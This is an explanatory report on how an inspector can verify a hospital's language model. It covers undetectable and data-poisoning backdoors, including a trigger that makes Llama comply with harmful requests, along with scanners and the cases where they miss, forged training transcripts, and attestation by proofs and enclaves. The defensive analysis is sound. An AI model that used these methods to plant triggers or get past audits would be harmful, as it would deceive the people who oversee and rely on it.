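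*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, on the assumption that honest producers obfuscate their models before release to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The inspector then has to distinguish an obfuscated honest model from an obfuscated dishonest one, and the obfuscation hides the backdoor's signature check, which she might otherwise have seen.

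A small numerical change to a loan application can carry a hidden signal, but text can't be adjusted so finely. For language models, they therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

| Result | Models covered | What the inspector sees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | any classifier | inputs and outputs | one-way functions |
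| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | random Fourier features | all weights and the training data | hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | one hidden layer of random ReLU units | all weights and the training data | hardness of sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | neural networks obfuscated after training | all weights of the obfuscated model | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
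| Kalavasis and colleagues | language models obfuscated after training | all weights of the obfuscated model | the same, plus a steganographic function |

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says the form of obfuscation these constructions require is still impractical. The hospital's model is an ordinary network in a standard format. If a developer offered the hospital an obfuscated model, the inspector could refuse to approve it because nobody can read it.

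### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor that no one can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program that adds numbers gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The program never receives the original question. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which questions the program gets wrong.

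One of their methods applies the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose a hospital buys a risk score, and the true risk is close to a linear function of the patient's measurements. Because the model's score for the patient might be corrupted, the user instead picks two random points on a straight line through the patient's measurements, gets the model's scores for those points, and extrapolates from them to the patient. She repeats this several times and takes the median. This works because an attacker who can corrupt the score for any particular patient still can't corrupt the scores for most random points without spoiling the model's overall accuracy.

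The method needs no new data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, the number of measurements. But it magnifies errors. The answer is guaranteed to be within δ only if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 50 measurements, the model must be a thousand times more accurate than the answer the user wants. If the noise in the real data is harmless, a refined version loses somewhat less accuracy and prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction for a chosen patient up or down.

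Another method works for tasks where the answer depends mostly on a limited number of patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data. The result is a clean model that doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

All of these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can easily check with random samples. They also require the true answers to follow one of a few simple mathematical forms, which the user generally has to take on trust. The linear and decision-tree results further assume that inputs are spread evenly over the range of possibilities. Discharge letters meet none of these conditions, so the hospital can't clean its language model this way. The methods might one day suit a simple risk score.

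In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input. This method relies less on the form of the task, but it works only if the user knows how large a change the trigger makes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt all of its neighbours, so averaging over them gives the corrupted answer.

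### An honest producer with poisoned data

An outsider could also put a backdoor in an honest developer's model by planting documents on the public web. People used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each of the main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for choosing the amount of training data. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish.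 A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of data and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The triggered output was clearly garbled. Its perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

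The pattern also held in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused when they used a similar trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would have seen nothing wrong.

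Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and a subtle preference for one drug might take more documents. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. So 250 documents might not be enough to corrupt a finished product, but an honest developer can't assume that the size of its training data protects it.

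There is better news about working out what the trigger is. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through poisoned examples can't achieve the secrecy of a digital signature. The attacker's examples S show which inputs are triggers, and ordinary training has to learn the rule from them. Let B be a test of whether the backdoor fires. Then

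h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that recognises triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate recogniser. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it's also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko confirmed this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when learning it was a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

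The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't tell the inspector whether a model has a backdoor. She would also need examples of the trigger, which she is unlikely to have before something goes wrong. After an incident, an honest developer could search its own training data for the poisoned documents. A dishonest developer could also alter the weights directly or tamper with the training randomness. Kaneko excludes attackers who do either, and so excludes the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

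### Scanners for language models

Several groups have built scanners that search a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft announced one for models with public weights (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*). The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises how the scanner works. The scanner gets the model to produce text and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then tries each fragment as a possible trigger and ranks the candidates by how they change the model's outputs and its attention (how it weighs different parts of its input). The scanner needs no retraining or advance knowledge of the harmful behaviour.

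Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of these six.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate, but 13 clean models are too few to establish this. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. Missed backdoors matter more to the hospital, and the scanner missed 5 of the 41, even though the researchers had planted them in a standard way.

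Other researchers have found conditions under which such scanners fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that a poisoned model's trigger will appear in its output if it generates enough text. The trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples of free text was related to the backdoor. The test used short samples and covered only the scanner's first step, so the full scanner might have done better. Comparing the suspect model with a second model made the one relevant sample stand out, but that sample wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

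A model can also be biased without a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that had learned biased content for a whole task, and it flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.143, slightly below the 0.169 of clean models, so a lower alarm threshold wouldn't have helped. On a public model with an ordinary trigger, the same scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a score of 0.863.

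Still, the scanner's output contained fragments of the biased content for all 18 models, so a person who read it might have become suspicious despite the "clean" verdict. Bias of this kind should also be easier to catch by ordinary testing, because it affects a large share of the relevant cases. If the hospital's model favours one manufacturer in every letter about blood pressure, an inspector who thinks to compare manufacturers would probably find the bias in a few hundred such letters.

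*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one activated by fine-tuning. A scan of the developer's download would come too early to catch the second kind. The inspector should therefore scan the model as the hospital runs it, after any compression and further training.

How precisely the verifier has to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger depends on the attacker's skill. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, which makes them easier for a scanner to find. The backdoors in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned responded to a much narrower range of inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme, describes the same difficulty in models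 that recognise objects in images. Attackers can train such a model to respond only to one exact pattern, and a scanner that doesn't reconstruct this pattern misses the backdoor.

Looking at a model's internal activity may work better than searching for triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and suppressing some features stopped the switch. But the researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which the hospital's inspector can't do.

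Another approach is to detect the backdoor when it fires. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random normal one. Some worked without examples of the trigger. The hospital has the weights, so it could in principle run such a detector on every request. However, researchers had deliberately trained the test models to misbehave, and a real backdoor might produce different internal activity.

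Suppose that before the scan, the inspector believes one model in 100 has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner misses 12% of these and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance of such a backdoor to about one in 800. This is useful if the inspector is worried about an outsider who poisoned the training data and never saw the finished model. It is much weaker evidence if she suspects the developer, who could run the same scanner before release and keep changing the backdoor until the scan came back clean.

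## What a producer can show about how a model was trained

If tests and scans of the finished model resolve few of a verifier's doubts, the verifier can ask the producer how it trained the model. The producer can state what it did, provide records of it, or prove that the records match the weights. The law mostly requires statements and records, and the methods of proof are still experimental.

### What producers must state

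Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires producers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to describe how they trained them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page as of July 2026, a producer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

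The information for downstream companies includes the type and provenance of the data and how the producer curated it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines. The hospital would probably be entitled to this if it built the model into its own system. But producers who release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The hospital's model is small and free to download, so its developer probably has to provide only the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption seems misplaced from an inspector's point of view, because she can't recover the training data from the weights.

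A second European Commission document, *General FAQ*, describes the compulsory template for the summary. The producer lists the large public datasets it used, describes its private ones, and discloses whether it trained on its users' data. For text collected from the web, it names its crawlers and the top 10% of the domains they visited. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list might show the inspector that a drug manufacturer's website was a major source, but it wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned pages on an obscure site.

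Many of the published summaries are vague. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades published summaries for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group found none. Among the 64 summaries it had graded, the best came from small producers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and C or lower for usefulness.

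AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives examples from an earlier round. Most producers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. None identified the websites they had crawled themselves. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a step to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

AIAL grades how much a producer discloses. It usually can't check whether the disclosure is true because most training data is secret, so a false summary could get an A+.

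False statements carry a legal risk. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. (Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.) The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't sufficient. This should discourage lies that somebody is likely to discover, but nobody is likely to discover a lie about a few hundred documents among millions.

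A model card likewise contains only the producer's own claims. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that cards are often vaguer about training data and hardware than about how people should use the model.

### When a modifier becomes answerable

The volunteer who compressed the hospital's copy also changed the model, as would a company that trained it further on medical text. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model takes on a producer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used in the original training.

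Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, explains that this figure is a proxy for the broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier who can't estimate the original compute uses a third of 10^23 operations instead, or a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk.

Hardly anyone who adapts a model will reach these thresholds. Suppose the hospital trains a model of eight billion parameters further on a million discharge letters of 500 tokens each. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

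6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^8) = 2.4 × 10^19

operations. This is more than a thousand times below the lower fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22. A modifier who did cross the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new data.

The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, as intended, but compute is a poor measure of how much harm a modification can do. Souly and colleagues, for example, used very little compute to add backdoors by fine-tuning. The volunteer did no training and so owes the hospital nothing under these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

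### Committing to the training data

A developer that keeps its data secret can still publish a commitment to the whole dataset. When someone asks about a particular document, the developer can prove whether it is in the set. Meiklejohn and colleagues built such a scheme on a Merkle tree, the same structure that Sigstore's public log uses.

Suppose the developer has only three documents, A, B and C, and the tree has four slots, numbered 0 to 3. A fixed rule calculates each document's slot from its content. It puts A in slot 0, B in slot 1 and C in slot 3, which leaves slot 2 empty. The developer computes these hashes:

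h₀ = H(A), h₁ = H(B), h₂ = H(empty), h₃ = H(C)

h₀₁ = H(h₀, h₁), h₂₃ = H(h₂, h₃)

R = H(h₀₁, h₂₃)

It publishes only R, the root.

To prove that C is in the set, the developer gives the inspector h₂ and h₀₁. The inspector hashes her copy of C to get h₃. She combines h₂ and h₃ into h₂₃, then combines h₀₁ and h₂₃ into a root. If this root equals R, C was in the set when the developer published R, because nobody can feasibly find other values that lead to the same root.

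Now suppose she asks about D, a drug company's brochure, which the rule assigns to slot 2. The developer gives her h₃ and h₀₁. She hashes the marker for an empty slot and works her way up as before. If she gets R again, slot 2 was empty. D could not have been anywhere else, so it isn't in the set.

With only four slots, two documents would soon land in the same one. A real tree therefore has far more slots than documents, and the program stores only the branches that contain documents. The scheme also has to protect the other documents, because the developer reveals h₃ in the example, and the inspector could guess that C was in the set and confirm it by hashing her own copy. To prevent this, Meiklejohn and colleagues mix a random number into each document's hash. They also calculate each document's slot with a secret key, in a way that lets the developer prove the slot is correct without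 revealing the key.

All this is cheap. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single answer took tens of microseconds.

The scheme's main weakness is that it recognises only exact copies. A developer that deleted one comma from the brochure before training on it could still prove that the original was not in the training set. The scheme therefore suits narrow questions, such as whether the developer trained on a poisoned page of which someone has saved an exact copy. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another.

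### Training transcripts

To confirm that the weights came from the data, someone has to check the training itself. The inspector could repeat all of it, but this would take as much computation as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited.

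Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeats only parts of the run. They designed it for disputes over who owns a model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives these to the verifier together with the data in the order it used them. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ. She starts from the first, trains on the data listed for that segment, and ends with weights Ŵᵢ. She accepts the segment if

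‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)] < ε

The ratio divides the distance between the verifier's result and the developer's by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. She has to allow some difference because tiny hardware errors mean that no two training runs end with exactly the same weights. If she sets the threshold ε too low, she will reject honest developers, and if she sets it too high, she will accept forgeries.

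Researchers soon found ways to forge these transcripts. A forger who has only the final weights can begin the transcript from supposedly random starting weights that are close to the final ones, and statistical checks on the starting weights are too loose to prevent this. The forger can also invent training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each step moves the weights in the direction the forger needs. For small networks, another group forged transcripts that supported false claims about the training data.

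Proof-of-learning also protects only against forgers who use less computing power than the original training took. This protection is enough in an ownership dispute, because a thief who had to redo all the work would gain little. It doesn't help an inspector who suspects the developer, because the developer did train the model and may devote as much computing power as it likes to hiding what it used.

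Choi and colleagues therefore pose a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The verifier receives all the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, and should catch any feasible forgery, however much computing power the forger uses.

Their first defence removes the developer's freedom to choose the random numbers. The developer must derive the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, from the data:

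s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins two values end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow more than one experiment. A public algorithm turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives entirely different starting weights and a different order, so the developer can't start close to a chosen result. It also can't craft examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the examples before it knows the starting weights.

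The second defence exploits a habit of neural networks. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d)

where loss is the model's prediction error, d is a training example and W a checkpoint. In an honest transcript, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then slowly fades. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data without doing any training.

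They tried the method on GPT-2, an old language model, in a version with 124 million parameters that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

| What the dishonest developer did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints in between to hide the jump | The invented checkpoints had not memorised their data |
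| Skipped some of the data it declared | The segment showed too little memorisation |
| Added data it did not declare | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far and retraining the segment gave a different result |

Choi and colleagues report that their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. That figure covers only the new tests, run on a 1% sample of the data. It excludes retraining, which is the only check that confirms undeclared data. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining one adds about 5.6%, for a total of nearly 7%. If a developer added undeclared data in one segment without causing a visible jump, a verifier who retrained one segment at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of choosing the right one.

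The protocol does not rule out backdoors. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it misses small additions of data. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model. The protocol also misses small direct edits to the weights, which can carry a backdoor too. A developer might also be able to hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

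The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The developer can't derive a seed from the data because the data doesn't exist before training begins. Developers of today's assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the last stages of training, so the protocol covers the earlier stages at best.

The experiments were also small. By the six-operations estimate, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations. The Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23, about 15,000 times more. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, up to the one billion parameters that Choi and colleagues tested, which is somewhat encouraging. They call their tests an opening proposal and expect others to attack the tests.

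### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A transcript requires the producer to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which few producers will want to do. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the producer keep them secret. The producer commits to the data and the starting weights, then proves that the stated procedure, applied to them, produces the final weights.

Such a proof has to cover every step of training. A program turns each step into a long list of equations between whole numbers, which connect the old weights, a batch of data and the new weights. The developer proves that it knows secret values that satisfy all the equations. It can keep the final proof short by making each step's proof also confirm the previous one, so that the verifier checks only the last. The equations must hold exactly, so the developer can't hide a small edit to the weights within an error tolerance.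 Nor can it hide a change in a segment the verifier doesn't sample, because the proof covers every step.

A 2025 review by Meiklejohn and colleagues cites systems for proving how a model was trained. Two of them handle only logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The system from Eisenhofer and colleagues (2025) also handles neural networks, and the one from Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) handles deep neural networks, which have many layers. All these systems produce large proofs or take a long time to produce them, and none had been shown to scale to large models at the time of the review.

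Even a moderate overhead would make proofs of training impractical for a large developer. If proving took a thousand times as long as training, a one-day run would need almost three years of proving on the same machines. A hospital buying a simple risk score might reasonably ask for such a proof in the next few years. For a language model, training inside a trusted execution environment that attests to the data is more realistic.

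### What a perfect proof would leave open

Suppose that researchers solved the cost problem and the developer could prove exactly that

W = Train(D, r)

where W is the final weights, D the committed data and r the random numbers. The inspector would then know how the developer made the model. She still wouldn't know whether it hides anything.

The developer only has to exhibit one dataset and one training run that produce the weights to prove where they came from. Proving that the model has no hidden behaviour would mean ruling out bad answers on every possible input, and there are far too many inputs to go through. It would also require a definition of a bad discharge letter precise enough for a mathematical proof. A proof that the developer trained on D is still valid if D contains poisoned documents, just as the proofs in Luck and colleagues' forged-data attack were valid.

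An inspector who insisted on seeing the training data, D, could still miss poisoned documents in it. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on about 260 billion tokens, which included 250 poisoned documents. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the data contained roughly 155 million documents. An inspector reading them at random would need to read nearly two million for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. A program could read them all, but somebody would have to tell it what to look for.

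Still, an exact proof would leave a dishonest developer far fewer ways to hide something in a model. The developer could not edit the weights after training. If the proof also fixed the random numbers, the developer could not use the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid by rigging them. An inspector would have to check the training code and the architecture for built-in tricks, but both are short compared with the data. The model could still learn a backdoor from its training examples. By Kaneko's result, the attacker's examples reveal the trigger rule, and they would be somewhere in the committed data, so an investigator would know where to search after a suspicious incident. This seems to be the best argument for demanding proofs of training, even though they can't establish that a model is safe.

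The seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol mostly controls the randomness. One gap is that the developer picks s_rand, so it can choose from about four billion sets of starting weights, and from more if it makes trivial changes to the data. Trial and error on this scale won't produce a pattern as elaborate as a cryptographic backdoor, but the developer could search for starting weights with a weaker property it wants.

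The inspector can close this gap by supplying a random number of her own. The developer first commits to the data. The inspector then announces her number, and the seed is the hash of the commitment and the number together, so neither of them can steer the result alone. If the developer knew her number in advance, it could keep adjusting the data until it got a seed it liked. This procedure adds almost no work, but it has to happen before training starts. The hospital's developer has already trained its model, so the inspector can no longer ask for this procedure.

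### What to ask of small and large producers

A small company that adapts an existing model can reasonably be expected to name that model and publish its hash, commit to its own data, and keep its code, settings and seed. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that such a company could prove that it added no new copyrighted images and leave the scrutiny of the original model to others. The inspector could also repeat the whole run. The example with a million discharge letters took 2.4 × 10^19 operations, and a processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second would finish them in under three days. The EU's rules don't require any of this from a company so far below the threshold, so the hospital would have to require it in the contract.

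A large producer can devote more compute to verification than its verifier can. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, 1.3% of the training compute is 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than the Commission's threshold for an entire general-purpose model. The producer would have to provide the machines. Choi and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so that the data and weights never leave it. They also suggest that the verifier could ask the producer to retrain one segment with more frequent checkpoints, then repeat this on shorter and shorter segments until one is small enough for her to check herself.

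A regulator could reasonably ask a large developer to commit to its data before training, accept a random number from outside, keep its checkpoints and allow checks on a few segments of the training run. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a similar role for a regulator that may see the data and won't collude with the developer. The regulator could check the training once and vouch for the commitment. If the hospital's inspector trusts the regulator, she could then ask the developer about particular documents with almost no effort. Demanding a zero-knowledge proof of an entire frontier training run would be unreasonable today. For the reinforcement-learning stage, even a large developer can currently offer little more than its own records.

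## Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose the inspector tested and approved the hospital's model six months ago, and now needs to know whether the same model is still writing the discharge letters. How she can check depends on who might have replaced it.

If the hospital runs the model itself, the operator is the suspect. If a cloud host runs the model and sells its answers, the host could save money by switching to a smaller model, and may deceive the hospital by doing so. If the hospital buys access from the developer, the producer is the suspect. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares this last case to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner under test than on the road. A vendor could train a cautious version of its model, report its safety results, and then serve a version that performs better but never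 had the safety training.

Anyone can download the hospital's model, so the inspector can test her own copy and then only has to show that the server runs the same model. If the weights were secret, she would also have to show that the reported score came from a real model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

South and colleagues built a system for secret models. The developer first rewrites the model as a circuit, which is a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps and table look-ups. From the circuit it generates a large proving key for itself and a small verification key for everyone else. It then runs the model on a test case x in the ordinary way, gets the answer y, and makes a proof π that weights with the hash H(W) produce y from x. It publishes

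(x, y, π, H(W))

for every case. The inspector checks the proofs, confirms that the hash is the same each time, and counts the correct answers. A developer that wants to keep the answers private can add a proof that it counted correctly, and publish only the score.

The hash also links the test to later use. If a doctor doubts a particular answer, she can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produce it.

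*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that allows a wider range of questions. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that it trained the weights on that data. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it was computed correctly. The researchers used the method on a small film-recommendation model to check whether the system was hiding a particular film. Estimating the film's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Comparing a rightsholder's pictures with 1,020 training images cost $108. The method keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture.

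These prices are for small models. South and colleagues measured how the cost grows:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one answer | Time to check the proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.7 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
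| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of operations, not parameters, so nanoGPT takes about 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many parameters. For a language model, each proof covers only one token. A 500-token letter from nanoGPT would take 16 days to prove on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The hospital's model has about 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

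Researchers have since reduced this overhead. *Artemis* (2024) addresses the step that confirms the weights in the proof match the published commitment, which had become a major source of overhead. For one image model, it cut the overhead of this step from 11.5 times to 1.1 times. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a paper by Lim and Yong on proofs for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Judging by its title, that method proves only a sample of the model's layers, so it would have some probability of catching a cheat, whereas a full proof is nearly certain to catch one. *Show Me You Comply* describes another sampling scheme, which hides known test inputs among the real ones and took 22 seconds per token on a model with seven billion parameters. It concludes that full proofs justify their overhead mainly for occasional audits on demand.

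Because proofs are slow to produce, South and colleagues suggest that the server answer at once and produce a proof later, either for every answer or only for those that somebody challenges. If the user pays c for each challenge and challenges a fraction p of answers, a reward of c/p for exposing a false one would cover her costs. At $5 a challenge and one challenge per hundred answers, the reward would be $500.

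A late proof shows slightly less than an immediate one: the provider has the approved model and this model can produce the answer, but another model may have produced it at the time. This is harmless if the approved model would always have given the same answer. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an approved model could produce almost any letter with a small probability. The provider would have to fix the random numbers in advance for the proof to show much.

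None of this is necessary for a model that anyone can download. South and colleagues acknowledge that there is no point in using a proof to hide weights that are already public. The hospital's inspector can rerun the test herself, but she still needs evidence that the server is running the model she tested.

### Tests inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can supply that evidence at a lower cost. *Attestable Audits* describes a chain of steps from the computer's startup to a single answer:

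1. The processor starts the enclave from a published software image. A security chip hashes the image and the firmware, and signs the result with a key that is supposed never to leave the chip.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the signed statement includes the public one. The developer and the inspector check the signature and compare the hash with that of an image they trust.
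3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The inspector does the same with her test program and cases.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the program and the cases to one overall score. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When the service goes live, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer.

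The last step is what prevents a switch, but only if somebody checks the statements. If the hospital's software displays letters without this check, the IT department could send the doctors' notes to another server and nobody would notice.

In the prototype, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, ran in an Amazon enclave on an ordinary processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 500-token letter would take four and a half minutes. A graphics processor running the 16-bit version produced 202 tokens a second. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor, although the paper's introduction gives 21.7, which is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the increase comes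 from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave itself only about doubles the price. *Attestable Audits* estimates that graphics processors with built-in protection would reduce the overhead to about five times. That would be affordable for a hospital and far below the cost of a zero-knowledge proof.

An enclave can also compress a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one, so the inspector would not have to repeat the compression. *Attestable Audits* suggests that a developer could then have the small version audited, deploy the large one, and treat the audit as a good approximation. This seems unwise because the statement proves where the small version came from but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9%. The inspector should test the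 version that doctors will use.

The inspector also has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and owns the rented servers, so an inspector who suspects the cloud host would be relying on that host's own signature. A processor from a company that doesn't run the data centre would be better. *Attestable Audits* also proposes repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose whose signature to trust. But every maker's enclave would then hold the secret weights and test cases, and a flaw in any one design could leak them.

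Enclaves also have to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. *Attestable Audits* claims that memory encryption keeps such attackers out, but it also cites published attacks on this kind of hardware, including one from 2025 that makes the processor look for its data in the wrong place in memory. The statement includes the versions of the firmware and the image, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but they have no way to spot a flaw that only an attacker knows. Anyone who extracted the signing key could also sign a statement about a test that never took place. A hospital that rents servers should therefore ask who has physical access to them.

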